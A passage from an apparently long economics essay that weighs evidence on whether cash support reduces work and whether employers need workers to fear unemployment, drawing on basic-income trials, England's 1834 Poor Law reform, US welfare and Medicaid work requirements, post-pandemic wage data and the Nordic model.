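### Whole towns and whole countries

A few studies cover places where everybody could get the money. One of Mincome's sites was Dauphin, a town of about 10,000 people, where any family with a low enough income could claim. In 2017 the sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated that the share of people there in the labour market fell by 11.3 percentage points relative to a comparison group, far more than in Winnipeg. They attributed nearly 30% of the fall to living among others on the scheme. The estimate comes from small surveys, and the payment shrank as earnings rose, so the fall is not purely an income effect.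 It is still the best evidence that trials on scattered individuals miss part of the effect.

Calnitsky also used an old survey of employers and concluded in a 2020 article that the payments had tightened the local labour market and raised wages. Economic theory predicts this effect when everyone has a better alternative to their current job, and a trial that paid only scattered individuals could not have detected it.

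Alaska's dividend is much smaller, at $1,606 in 2019, which is less than Rosa's $200 a month, but it has no end date. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began in 1982. Employment in Alaska did not fall, and part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people work less while their spending in local shops and restaurants creates jobs for others. Corinth and Mayhew cite another study, by Feinberg and Kuehn, which found that work fell by 1.4% to 1.8% for 10% more income. The Eastern Cherokee in North Carolina share casino profits among all members of the tribe, and Akee and colleagues found no effect on whether parents worked.

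From late 2010, Iran replaced cheap fuel and bread with monthly cash for almost everyone, worth about 29% of the median household's income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no overall fall in work. But families were paying much more for petrol and bread, and inflation soon reduced the value of the cash, so they gained less than the 29% suggests. Taiwan's government, according to Santens, plans to pay every resident an "AI dividend" of NT$10,000 (roughly $300) in 2027, which is too little for anyone to leave a job.

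In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about $22 a month for 12 years, starting in 2018. Early results from Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues show that people did not work less overall but moved from wage jobs to their own small businesses, much as the freed people of Jamaica did. The result may not carry over to a rich country. Many people in a Kenyan village want to trade or farm for themselves, but an American cleaner with $1,000 a month may have neither the land nor the customers to do so. The result is still relevant to the claim that employers depend on people needing work, because employers had fewer people to hire even though total work did not fall.

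### Which jobs do people leave?

If people are like Rosa, they leave unpleasant jobs first when they receive cash, so work in hospital cleaning could fall a lot even if the average fall is modest.

No trial has paid cleaners and librarians and compared them. The evidence that exists is indirect:

- **Sweden:** Winners were no more likely than others to change employer, industry or occupation. The response was similar for people with more and less education.
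- **Texas and Illinois:** People without a degree cut their work more than graduates. But people above the poverty line cut their income more than people below it. Recipients who had jobs were in no better ones than the control group, on measures that included pay, benefits, safety from sudden cancelled shifts and how fairly the boss treated them. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out a rise in hourly pay of more than 58 cents.
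- **Germany:** Recipients were no more likely to move to a new employer. The lowest monthly pay for which they said they would accept a new job was €2,424, against €2,497 for the others.

The German figures are hard to reconcile with Rosa's arithmetic. She asked for 25% more pay after receiving a payment worth a quarter of her other income. The Germans' payment was worth about 60% of theirs, yet allowing for chance, they asked for at most about 4% more. However, most of them already had jobs, and someone in work compares a new job with her current one, not with living on €1,200. Their answers show that they didn't become pickier about changing jobs, but not how much pay they would have wanted for cleaning wards.

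The Swedish results are somewhat reassuring, because education roughly predicts who does unpleasant work. If many people had left cleaning jobs, the response would probably have been larger among the less educated. But the comparison of occupations covers only people who were still employed, and nobody reports what jobs the 2% who stopped working had left. The American results on education point the other way, though Vivalt and colleagues treat them as exploratory.

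Cash did not help people get better jobs either. Recipients in Texas and Illinois were more likely to say that they would insist on interesting or meaningful work, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked. This is disappointing for Van Parijs, but his argument is about what happens when everyone can refuse lousy jobs at once. That has been studied only in Dauphin, where pay did rise.

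### What would change minds

Suppose a region with a million people paid everybody enough to live on and credibly promised that the payments would last. Townsend's followers should change their minds if, after ten years, hospitals and care homes there had filled their jobs at pay the region could afford. This would be true even if pay had risen by 60%, like that of the hospital cleaners in the town with a hundred, as long as people were willing to pay it. A small fall in total work would not settle the question, because Townsend's followers could reply that the people who stopped working were the ones whose work mattered.

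Supporters of a basic income should worry if labour force participation fell as it did in Dauphin and kept falling as a new generation grew up with the money. They should worry more if hospital wards stayed dirty even after cleaners' pay doubled. Surveys showing that recipients are happier or have paid off their rent can't show whether either would happen, and neither can another pilot with 50 people.

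A cheaper test is possible now. A trial could recruit a few thousand people from necessary jobs and a few thousand from pleasanter jobs at similar pay, give half of each group the money for ten years, and record who leaves. It still wouldn't show how pay would change, but it would show whether the money leads more people to leave necessary jobs than pleasanter ones.

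## What happened when support was cut to make people work

If Townsend was right that only need gets the worst jobs done, people should work more when a government takes support away, and the country should produce more. England cut support in 1834, and the United States has done so several times since 1996. Unlike trials, these cuts usually apply to everyone in a place, so employers and pay can adjust too.

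### Wages made up by the parish

The parish relief that Townsend attacked went back to laws of 1598 and 1601. According to the economic historian George Boyer, about 11% of the population received relief in 1802–03, and spending peaked at 2.7% of national income in 1818–20. Earlier, most recipients had been old people, widows and orphans. By 1820 nearly two-thirds of recipients in the south and east were male, and many were of working age.

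Critics called the payments to working men the Speenhamland system, after the place in Berkshire where magistrates met in May 1795, when bread was very expensive. The magistrates guaranteed each family a weekly income that rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. Clark and Page describe a similar rule at Todenham in Gloucestershire in *Welfare Reform, 1834* (2008). The parish reckoned that a couple with four children needed ten shillings a week. If the father earned eight shillings, the parish added two, and if he earned nine, it added one.

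Parish support fell by the full amount of any pay rise and made up any pay cut, so neither changed a labourer's income. The American trials of the 1970s, by contrast, took back only part of what people earned. In 81 of 261 rural parishes surveyed in 1832–33, the guarantee for a family with three young children was at least as high as a farm labourer's wage outside harvest. If support without work ever ruined a labour force, it should have done so in these parishes.

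Bread scales were less common than the fame of Speenhamland suggests. Boyer reports that parishes usually adopted them in years of high prices and then dropped them. More often, a parish gave a small sum to labourers with four or more children, or supported men whom farmers had laid off for the winter.

### The case for making relief unpleasant

In 1832 the government appointed a commission to investigate. Its findings, the *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*, written by the economist Nassau Senior and the reformer Edwin Chadwick, argued that a man who receives ten shillings every Saturday because he has a family of five has no reason to be skilled, honest or diligent. Farmers depended on those qualities because they could not supervise men scattered across hundreds of acres. At Eastbourne, fishermen with parish support would not go to sea in winter, so the boat owners had to hire crews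 from Hastings.

The commissioners also argued that relief was ruining the farmland that was taxed to fund it. At Cholesbury in Buckinghamshire, the poor tax rose from about £99 in 1816 to a yearly rate of £367 in 1832. The farmers gave up their tenancies, and all but sixteen acres went out of cultivation. The commissioners admitted that this was their only case of an abandoned parish, though they had reports of rents falling by half elsewhere.

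They did not want to let anyone starve. An extract on The Victorian Web shows that they distinguished indigence, the state of someone who cannot work or cannot earn a living by working, from poverty, the state of someone who "is forced to have recourse to labour" to live. They wanted the state to relieve indigence but not poverty. Economists would now call poverty in this sense the need to work.

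The commissioners' method was to make a pauper's life less attractive than that of the lowest-paid independent labourer, a principle known as "less eligibility". An able-bodied man who asked for help would get it only in a workhouse, where life was monotonous and confined. The commissioners concluded that a man who accepted was desperate and that one who refused could manage without help.

The workhouse test, which offered relief only inside a workhouse, saved money only if it deterred enough people from accepting. In 1842 it cost 63% more to support someone in a workhouse than at home, so a parish that had supported 100 people at home would save money only if at least 39 of them refused to go in. Parliament passed the New Poor Law in 1834, and real spending on relief per head fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841. But in 1841 parishes and the new unions of parishes were relieving about 85% of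 paupers outside workhouses.

Block and Somers (2003), in *In the Shadow of Speenhamland*, point out that the commissioners relied on stories from clergymen and parish officers and rarely questioned anyone who received relief. Many of the complaints were about men whom the parish had assigned to farmers under make-work schemes. One farmer said these men told him "if you discharge us, you must keep us". Such complaints describe workers whom farmers could not threaten with dismissal, so they are weak evidence about labourers whom farmers had chosen to hire.

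### What happened to rents

Clark and Page used farm rents to test the commissioners' case. A tenant farmer can pay his landlord whatever is left after wages, taxes and his own living expenses. If the poor tax falls by £1 and nothing else changes, competition among tenants should raise rents by about £1. If labourers also work harder, the farm yields more for the same wages and rents should rise by more than £1. If farmers must raise wages to replace the lost relief, rents should rise by less than £1, or even fall.

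Three accounts of the old relief system imply different effects on rents when relief was cut. If relief simply moved money from landowners to the poor, rents should rise by £1 for each £1 cut. The commissioners' account implies a rise of well over £1. In a 1964 article, the economist Mark Blaug argued that the old system had not made farm workers less efficient, lowered wages or depressed rents.

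Boyer's account implies that cutting relief should lower rents. In *Politics and Welfare*, he argues that grain farmers, who dominated parish government, used relief to make their neighbours pay part of the farmers' wage bill. Suppose a labourer will leave for a town unless he gets £26 a year. The farmer lays him off for the winter, and the parish provides £4 of the £26. If farmers pay three-quarters of the parish tax, and shopkeepers and craftsmen pay the rest, the winter costs the farmers £3. When relief stops, the farmers have to pay the whole £4 to keep him, so they can afford £1 less in rent.

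The reform cut relief much more in some parishes than in others, so they can be compared. Clark and Page found that parishes that had spent less than £0.60 per head barely changed their spending, which went from £0.42 to £0.40. Those that had spent more cut it from £1.07 to £0.68. A labouring family earned roughly £8 a year per person, so the larger cut was a large loss for anyone who depended on relief.

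A local boom could reduce relief and raise rents at the same time, which would make the cuts look more productive than they were. To avoid this, the researchers predicted each parish's cut from what it had paid in relief before the reform. Across 2,207 rural parishes, each £1 cut raised rents by about 25p, after adjusting for population density, enclosure of common land, the share of farm workers and the county.

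The margin of error runs from a fall of 39p to a rise of 89p. That range excludes the commissioners' prediction and narrowly excludes Blaug's, but is consistent with Boyer's. Without the adjustments, the estimate is £1.04, almost exactly what Blaug's account implies, and the margin of error includes gains well above £1. The adjusted figure deserves more weight because rents in the south-east and the north could have moved apart for many reasons. In the version published in 2019, Clark and Page still concluded that there was no evidence of any of the alleged social costs.

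If relief had kept surplus labourers in the villages, parishes with big cuts should have lost population to the towns. The study found no significant effect on population across 6,948 rural parishes. Its best estimate is that a cut worth 5% of wages, twice the average cut, reduced a parish's population by 0.7% over ten years.

Clark and Page conclude that most of the relief parishes cut had been topping up wages, so farmers had to pay more when it stopped. That is close to Boyer's view, but his explanation, that grain farmers exploited the system, doesn't account for spending in towns. Town parishes in the south-east had few grain farmers, yet they spent £0.78 per head on relief, against £0.25 in the north. Clark and Page suspect that southerners were more willing to pay for relief.

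### Polanyi's version

Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that England had no competitive labour market until 1834, because a guaranteed living and a wage system could not coexist. He also thought Speenhamland ruined the people it was meant to help, because employers could pay almost nothing while the parish made up the difference, and labourers had no reason to work well.

Polanyi thought the labour market that followed 1834 did so much damage that society had to protect itself with factory laws and trade unions. He also blamed the laws against unions for low wages under Speenhamland, and thought relief might have raised pay if labourers had been free to organise.

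Block and Somers, who admire Polanyi's theory, think he was wrong about the history. Farmers competed for good workers, and a labourer could often walk to a job in the next parish, so a farmer who cut wages risked losing his best men. Block and Somers blame rural poverty mainly on the loss of spinning and other cottage industries and on the slump after 1815. Blaug, in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law* (1963), listed eight Speenhamland counties, including Norfolk and Essex, where wages were higher in 1824 than in 1795.

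Polanyi's mechanism could still work where a top-up replaces all of a worker's lost pay. It wouldn't apply to a basic income, because a worker whose employer cut her pay would lose the full amount of the cut. Politicians have often missed this difference. Block and Somers recount that in 1969 an adviser to President Nixon circulated extracts from Polanyi to argue against a plan for a guaranteed family income. Nixon had his staff check the history, and the plan later failed in the Senate.

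### What the savings cost

Farmers may have replaced much of the lost relief on average, but they could not easily do so for each family, because parishes had paid by the number of children and farmers paid by the day. Suppose ten labourers together lose ten shillings a week of relief, and their employer pays each man a shilling a week more. A bachelor is then a shilling better off, while a man who had been getting four shillings for his five children is three shillings worse off.

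Green, Geisler Mesevage and colleagues, in *The New Poor Law and the health of the population*, found that each 10% cut in relief was associated with a 1.5% to 2% rise in early childhood deaths. They estimate that the New Poor Law as a whole raised deaths between the ages of one and four by 8% to 10% and reduced rural life expectancy by 2% to 4%. King's College London (2025) reports that the study covered more than 7,700 rural parishes and that the loss of family allowances was a key factor.

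Crime also rose. *Welfare Cuts and Crime* (Melander and Miotto, 2023) compares 52 English and Welsh counties using more than 250,000 criminal charges. It estimates that the cuts led to about 2,700 extra non-violent property crimes a year, such as theft and poaching, an increase of 17.2%. Charges aren't the same as crimes, and frightened landowners may have prosecuted more eagerly. But the effect was strongest in winter, when farms had little work to offer, so cutting support could do little to move people into jobs.

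### The American reform of 1996

Until 1996, Aid to Families with Dependent Children paid cash mainly to poor single mothers and withdrew most of it if they earned money. Congress replaced it with a programme that limited federal support to five years in a lifetime and required states to move recipients into work. States could meet their work targets partly by cutting the number of families on the rolls, including by turning people away.

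The number of families receiving cash aid fell from about 4.4 million in 1996 to 2.2 million in 2000. The share of never-married mothers with a job rose from about 44% in 1993 to 66% in 2000. Supporters of work requirements still cite this as their best case, and it is by far the strongest one in this section.

At the same time, unemployment fell, reaching 4% in 2000, so employers hired people they would once have rejected. Congress had also expanded the earned income tax credit, which adds to the pay of low earners, mostly parents. The maximum credit for a mother with two children rose from $1,511 in 1993 to $3,556 in 1996. She got nothing without a job, and at low wages the credit added 40 cents to each dollar she earned.

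Bruce Meyer and Dan Rosenbaum attributed about 60% of the rise in single mothers' employment between 1984 and 1996 to the earned income tax credit. In 2019, Henrik Kleven of Princeton challenged the consensus that the credit raised employment. He examined every expansion of the credit since 1975 and found a clear rise in employment after only one, the 1993 expansion, which coincided with an economic boom and welfare reform. He found no such rise among single mothers who qualified for the credit but were not exposed to welfare reform. Other economists, including Diane Schanzenbach and Michael Strain, still find that the credit raised employment.

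If Kleven is right, cutting support raised employment more than rewarding work did. His results also imply that it did so in an unusually strong economy, and nobody can say precisely how much of the rise would have happened in a weak one.

In the 1990s the research organisation MDRC evaluated eleven mandatory welfare-to-work programmes in randomised trials. Most raised employment at first, but the gains had largely faded after five years, because mothers in the control groups found jobs too. Families gained about as much in earnings as they lost in benefits, so their incomes barely changed. The most successful programme, in Portland, Oregon, raised earnings by about a quarter over five years. Its staff encouraged mothers to hold out for a better job instead of taking the first one on offer.

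The share of low-income single mothers with neither wages nor welfare rose from about 12% in 1996 to 20% in 2008.

### When most people already work

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to enforce a work requirement in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to report 80 hours a month of work, training or volunteering, and lost their cover for the rest of the year if they failed to do so for three months. More than 18,000 people lost cover before a federal judge stopped the scheme in March 2019.

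Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard surveyed people in Arkansas and three other states before and during Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement. Among the Arkansans it targeted, the uninsured share rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, and employment did not rise. More than 95% of the people covered by the requirement already met it or qualified for an exemption, so it could move very few people into work. Many people lost their insurance because they had not heard of the requirement or had failed to report their hours. In a follow-up, about half of those who had lost coverage reported serious trouble with medical debts.

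Work requirements for food aid had a similar result. Adults without children can receive this aid for only three months in three years unless they work or train for 20 hours a week. For many years the rule ended at a person's fiftieth birthday, so people just under and just over 50 were otherwise alike. Colin Gray and colleagues compared the two groups in Virginia. They found that the requirement cut participation by 53% among those it covered but found no effect on employment. Homeless people were especially likely to drop out.

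### Ending unemployment benefits early

In 2021 the federal government was adding $300 a week to unemployment benefits and paying people whom the normal system excluded, such as the self-employed. Employers complained that they could not find staff. This support was due to run until September, but starting in June about half the states, nearly all with Republican governors, ended some or all of it.

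Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues used bank records to follow more than 18,000 people who had been receiving benefits in April, in 19 states that cut off support and 23 that kept it. By early August, the share of people receiving benefits had fallen by 35 percentage points more in the states that cut off support, and the share in work had risen by 4.4 points more, so about eight people lost benefits for each extra person in work.

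Benefits fell by an average of $278 a week and earnings rose by $14, which replaced 5% of the loss. Spending fell by $145 a week. The cut was meant to help restaurants and shops find staff, but it also took money from their customers.

Harry Holzer, Glenn Hubbard and Michael Strain found a stronger response in the government's monthly household survey. The rate at which unemployed people aged 25 to 54 moved into work rose by about two-thirds after states ended the benefits. The researchers estimated that national unemployment in July and August would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower if every state had done the same. The survey covers few unemployed people in each state, so these figures are less certain, but in both studies some people took jobs sooner. Neither shows that staffing improved much overall. The *Wall Street Journal* calculated that payrolls grew by 1.33% between April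 and July in the states that ended benefits early and by 1.37% in the others.

### How much work, and in which jobs?

| Cut | Support lost | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1834 | Relief per head down 43% in ten years | None visible in rents or migration |
| US cash welfare, 1996 | Families on the rolls halved in four years | Large, but shared with the boom and the tax credit |
| Arkansas health insurance, 2018 | More than 18,000 people | None detectable |
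| Virginia food aid | Participation down 53% | None detectable |
| US unemployment benefits, 2021 | 35 in every 100 recipients | 4.4 in every 100 |

Cuts seem to raise employment when many recipients are able to work but don't, and employers want to hire them. Single mothers in the 1990s met both conditions. English labourers in winter had no one to hire them, and most of those affected in Arkansas either already had jobs or couldn't take one. In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, similarly found that work requirements had raised employment substantially in cash welfare, less in food aid, and little in Medicaid.

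The 1996 reform did also fill the kind of jobs Townsend had in mind. Pamela Loprest of the Urban Institute surveyed mothers who had left welfare by 1997. Of those with jobs, nearly half worked in services and about a quarter in shops and wholesale firms. More than a quarter worked mostly at night. Their median pay was $6.61 an hour. So need can push people into unpleasant jobs at low pay.

That doesn't show that the jobs would have stayed empty, since employers short of night cleaners in 1997 could have offered more than $6.61. It also overstates the gain in output, because when the mother of a two-year-old goes out to clean offices, someone else has to take over the work of looking after the child. Childcare took up a large part of the money states saved on cash welfare.

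The studies of Arkansas, Virginia and the 2021 benefit cuts do not report whether necessary jobs became easier to fill. With so few extra workers, the effect cannot have been large. Even if every new worker in the bank-records study had become a cleaner or a carer, the state would have cut off about eight people for each job filled.

### The rules in late 2026

The tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025 nevertheless extends a work requirement like Arkansas's to most of the country. By 1 January 2027, states that expanded Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act must require adults aged 19 to 64 in the expansion group to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, although the health secretary can give a state until the end of 2028. The law exempts parents of children aged 13 or under and people with serious health conditions. Nebraska announced that it would start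 in May 2026.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the federal Medicaid work requirement to leave about 5.3 million more people uninsured in 2034. In 2023 it expected a similar proposal to have a negligible effect on how much people worked. Georgia has had a similar requirement for a limited expansion of Medicaid since 2023. By the spring of 2025 the state had enrolled only a few thousand people and had spent about twice as much on administration as on health care.

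The same law extended the food aid time limit to people up to age 64 and to parents whose youngest child is at least 14. It also ended exemptions for veterans, homeless people and young adults who have left foster care. The budget office expects about 2.4 million fewer people to receive food aid in an average month.

States could once suspend the limit in places without enough jobs. Now, outside Alaska and Hawaii, they can do so only where unemployment is above 10%. If automation raised unemployment in a town from 4% to 9%, people there who had looked for work for three months without finding any would still lose support.

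European governments have tightened their rules less drastically. Since January 2025, people on France's minimum income have had to register with the employment service and, in most cases, do about 15 hours a week of training, job search or other activity. In December 2025 the German cabinet approved a stricter replacement for its basic unemployment support, planned for July 2026. Under the bill, job centres could cut payments by 30% for a missed duty and stop them for people who repeatedly missed appointments. The government expected to save less than €100 million a year directly, in a system that costs roughly €50 billion a year. This suggests that officials did not expect to find many people who could work but refused to.

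## Do firms do worse when workers can easily find another job?

Cutting support makes people need work more, but Kalecki, and Shapiro and Stiglitz in their model, focused more on unemployment. If they are right, people who could quickly find another job work less hard at their current one and ask for more money. Unemployment varies enough between years and places to test this.

### Working faster in a recession

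In *Making Do With Less*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2014) used records from a large, unnamed American services company. A computer timed how long each worker spent on each customer, as it might in a call centre. The records cover 23,580 workers and about 5.6 million working days from June 2006 to May 2010, before, during and after a deep recession. The company paid workers by the hour, not by output.

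Output per hour rose by 5.4% in the recession. Shedding slow workers and hiring better ones accounted for at most 27% of the increase. Most of the gain came from the same people working faster, and their quality scores did not fall.

Comparing states gives a better test. Unemployment rose from 3.3% to 11.2% in Florida but only from 4.4% to 7.1% in Kansas, while the company's work stayed the same everywhere. Output per hour rose by about 3.9% for each five-point rise in a state's unemployment. The slower half of the staff sped up by 5.7%, and the faster half hardly changed.

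So labor market slack does affect effort, even where managers can already see how fast everyone works. But this evidence comes from one company, where people can easily do the job faster. Lazear and colleagues also point out that people may accept harder work when their alternatives get worse, which wouldn't mean that firms need unemployment.

The effect is also smaller than the output lost by leaving people idle. If it held everywhere, cutting unemployment from 5% to 3% would lower output per hour by about 1.6%. But 2.1% more people would be working, so if they were as productive as other workers, total output would rise by about half a per cent.

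Need can also reduce effort. In Odisha, in eastern India, Supreet Kaur and colleagues hired poor workers to make disposable plates, paid them by the plate, and chose at random who would get part of their earnings early. Those paid early cleared debts and bought essentials. They then produced about 7% more than the others and made fewer careless mistakes, although their pay per plate was the same and nobody had threatened them. The gain was largest among the poorest. The experiment suggests that money worries can make people worse at their jobs, but it lasted only weeks and piece rates already rewarded effort, so it is weak evidence about hourly staff.

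### Pay where jobs are plentiful

Wages are usually lower in regions with higher unemployment, a pattern economists call the wage curve. *The Wage Curve Reloaded* (Blanchflower and Oswald, 2005) lists studies that found it in 43 places, including the United States. Its rule of thumb is an elasticity of −0.1, so wages in a region with 8% unemployment are about 7% lower than they would be with 4%. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results lowers the elasticity to about −0.07 and the gap to about 5%.

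Blanchflower and Oswald explain the pattern with a version of the no-shirking condition, in which frightened workers need less pay to make an effort. Weaker bargaining would produce the same curve. Either way, a fall in slack costs employers more in pay than in effort. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers get $60, and unemployment falls from 5% to 3%:

| | 5% unemployment | 3% unemployment |
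|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $100.50 |
| Wages | $60 | $63.50 |
| Left for owners | $40 | $37 |

The country is slightly richer but its business owners are 7.5% poorer, which would explain why employers might dislike a boom that benefits almost everyone else. However, the wage curve compares regions within a country, and a firm in one busy region cannot easily raise its prices when its competitors elsewhere don't. If unemployment falls everywhere, all firms can raise their prices more easily, so the wage curve may overstate how much of the cost of higher wages owners bear.

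Unemployment is also no longer a reliable measure of slack in the labour market. Blanchflower, Bryson and Spurling (2023), in *The Wage Curve After the Great Recession*, found that unemployment has not predicted pay in American states since 2008. The share of workers who have part-time jobs but want full-time ones has predicted pay, as has the share of adults outside the labour force. American unemployment fell below 5% in January 2016, but involuntary part-time work did not return to its 2007 level until July 2018. Wages grew by only 2.2% a year from 2011 to 2017, compared with about 4% before the recession.

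### The tight market after the pandemic

US unemployment stayed below 4% for more than two years from early 2022. *The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023) reports that real pay at the tenth percentile, where nine in ten workers earn more, rose by 7.8% between January 2020 and June 2023. But NBER's *Pandemic-Related Shifts in Low Wage Labor Markets* reports that by September 2022 real pay had fallen by 0.7% for middle earners and by 2.7% for those near the top.

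The narrowing was as strong in states that had never raised their minimum wage above the federal level, so minimum wage laws were probably not the cause. Autor and colleagues found that it came entirely from people who changed employers. In terms of Maria's calculation, their search was short and their next job was better.

Aboobaker and Skott (2025), in *The recent compression of US wage inequality*, think the tight labour market gets too much credit for narrowing the gap between high and low pay. The gap was already closing fast in the first half of 2021, when the labour market was still slacker than in 2019. They point to government payments, savings built up during lockdown, the health risks of many low-paid jobs, and the rush to rehire after hotels and restaurants had shed nearly half their staff. On this account, low-paid workers gained partly because they needed a wage less. Ending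 pandemic benefits early moved few people into work, but the benefits may still have helped workers hold out for better pay.

Profits did not collapse. Palazzo (2023), in *Corporate Profits in the aftermath of COVID-19*, a US Federal Reserve note, found that profit margins outside finance rose from 13% at the end of 2019 to 19% in mid-2021, then fell to 15% at the end of 2022. Subsidies and low interest rates explain much of the rise. The share of output left for owners and lenders after wages and wear on equipment, which excludes both, was 25.4% at the end of 2019 and 26.0% at the end of 2022. Dean Baker of CEPR, a Washington think tank, included subsidies and found a bigger rise, from 24.1% of corporate income before the pandemic to 27.0% in 2022. It was still 26.8% a year later, when most of the subsidies had ended.

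Some firms did worse. Among listed companies, the largest and the middle-sized both had margins of about 11% in 2010, but by the end of 2022 margins had risen to 13% for the largest and fallen to 8% for the middle-sized. A restaurant owner who complained in 2022 that staff had become expensive may have been right about his own business.

Customers paid part of the cost, since consumer prices rose by more than 9% in the year to June 2022. Wages cannot have been the main cause of that rise, because they rose more slowly than prices for most of the year. Output per hour fell by about 1.5% in 2022, which could support the view that people work less hard when they don't fear unemployment, but the reopening of hotels and restaurants, which produce relatively little per hour, also pulled down the average. Output per hour then recovered while jobs were still easy to find. Quartz (2026) puts its growth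 since the end of 2019 at 2.1% a year, the same as the average since 1947.

Two years of scarce labour evidently did no lasting harm to American profits. Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* found that low-paid workers had kept most of their relative gains up to November 2025, but that their real pay barely grew that year as the market cooled. Phillips's *A golden age of corporate profits* (2026) reports that after-tax profits rose 18.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, during the AI boom. Employees received 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, the smallest share in nearly a century, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

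### Full employment after the war

Two years is a short test of Kalecki's prediction, which was about lasting full employment. Western Europe and Japan had full employment for much longer. The growth rates below come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and the unemployment rates are approximate.

| | Unemployment, 1960–73 | Yearly growth in output per person, 1950–73 | Same, 1973–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
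| West Germany (all Germany later) | 1% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Japan | 1% | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| France | 2% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Britain | 2–3% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| United States | 5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The countries at the top of the table did best, which is the opposite of what we would expect if firms needed much slack. They did well partly because they started far behind the United States, with bombed cities and old equipment, and could copy American methods.

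They also had more spare labour than their unemployment rates suggest. In *Europe's Postwar Growth* (1967), the American economist Charles Kindleberger argued that a plentiful supply of workers from farms and from abroad had kept wages from rising faster than productivity. The share of Japan's workers in farming fell from about half in 1950 to about one in eight in 1973. West Germany took in millions of refugees from the east and had about 2.6 million foreign workers by 1973. Employers there who couldn't find unemployed Germans could recruit in Turkey. These countries are therefore good evidence that an economy can grow without many people out of work, but weaker evidence that it can grow without a reserve of people who need better jobs.

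### The profit squeeze

In *British Capitalism, Workers and the Profits Squeeze* (1972), Andrew Glyn and Bob Sutcliffe argued that full employment was destroying profits. The profit share of British companies' net output had fallen from about a quarter in the early 1950s to about an eighth in 1970. Strong unions pushed up wages, and foreign competition stopped firms from passing the cost on. Britain lost fewer than four million working days a year to strikes in the 1960s, but about 24 million in 1972. Italy lost nearly 38 million in 1969.

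Samuel Bowles, David Gordon and Thomas Weisskopf made a similar case for the United States in *Beyond the Waste Land* (1983), but put more weight on how hard people worked. American unemployment fell to 3.5% in 1969, and public support had grown more generous, so workers lost less by being fired. They argued that workers therefore resisted their bosses more, which reduced productivity and profits. James Rebitzer later found that between 1960 and 1980 productivity in American industries grew faster when unemployment was higher.

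British profits had been falling for years before the oil shock of 1973, so the rival explanation, higher oil prices, cannot account for the start of the squeeze. Oil went from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 in a few months from October 1973, which made importing countries poorer and factories built for cheap energy expensive to run.

Slower productivity growth is a more serious rival. The labour share rises whenever real hourly pay grows faster than output per hour. Suppose that real pay grows by 10 ÷ *u* per cent a year, where *u* is the unemployment rate in per cent. The rule is invented, but it has the right shape. Starting from a labour share of 60%, five years would bring it to:

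| Unemployment | Growth in real pay | If output per hour grows 5% a year | If output per hour grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 60% | 69% |
| 5% | 2% | 52% | 60% |

When productivity grows fast, owners can tolerate 2% unemployment indefinitely. When productivity growth slows, the same unemployment rate and the same pay rises cut sharply into their profits. By the early 1970s Europe and Japan had copied much of the technology available to them, so both explanations of the profit squeeze may be true. Workers could insist on their usual pay rises because jobs were plentiful, and firms could no longer afford those rises because productivity growth had slowed.

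Later events fit the argument about profits better than the one about effort. Unemployment reached about 10% in Western Europe in the 1980s, and the profit share recovered. Productivity growth did not, as it should have if workers had been slacking because they no longer feared losing their jobs. US productivity growth stayed low through the high unemployment of the early 1980s and picked up only in the late 1990s, when unemployment was falling to 4%.

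Aboobaker and Skott show a weaker form of the squeeze in American business cycles from 1949 to 2020. The wage share usually rises and falls after employment does. This is close to what Marx described, but the wage share moves by only a few percentage points, and the cycle corrects itself.

Japan shows that low unemployment doesn't have to reduce profits. Its unemployment rate has been around 3% or lower since 2017, yet real wages have hardly grown and company profits have repeatedly set records. Many women and older people have taken part-time jobs. Japanese workers also seldom change employers, so firms have little to fear from plentiful jobs elsewhere.

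### What the Nordic countries ask in return

For decades Sweden combined generous support with very low unemployment, which averaged about 2% from 1960 to 1990. But pay tended to rise faster than productivity, and governments devalued the krona several times, which made exports cheaper and restored profits without mass unemployment. The arrangement broke down in a banking and property crisis, and unemployment rose from under 2% in 1990 to more than 8% in 1993.

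Nordic unemployment is no longer especially low, and in Sweden it was close to 9% in 2025. But about 80% of Swedes, Danes and Norwegians aged 20 to 64 have a job, compared with about 75% of Americans. This is surprising because people there gain so little by working. Kleven calculated that after taxes and lost benefits, an average worker who takes a job in Denmark, Norway or Sweden can spend only about 20% of the pay, compared with 63% in the United States.

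Denmark is the clearest case of support with conditions. Firms can dismiss people fairly easily, and members of an unemployment insurance fund then get up to 90% of their old pay for up to two years, capped at a little over $3,000 a month. In return they must apply for jobs, record their applications, attend meetings, and accept suitable work or training. In the winter of 2005–06 the Danish authorities randomly assigned about half of the newly unemployed in two counties to earlier and more frequent meetings and compulsory programmes. Brian Krogh Graversen and Jan van Ours found that this group moved into work at a 30% higher rate than the rest.

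The second condition is public care. Danish parents pay at most a quarter of the cost of a nursery place, and local councils look after many frail old people. Without these services, a mother on modest pay might well spend most of her wages on childcare and decide to stay at home. Because the subsidy is worth most to people who work, it partly offsets the way taxes discourage work.

The third is collective bargaining. Agreements between unions and employers cover most workers, and exporting industries usually settle first and set the pattern for the rest. A union that represents most workers in an industry has to consider how its pay claim affects the country's exports, which a union at a single workplace can ignore. This can hold pay down when jobs are plentiful, and it may be why Blanchflower and Oswald report that pay responds somewhat less to local unemployment in Scandinavia.

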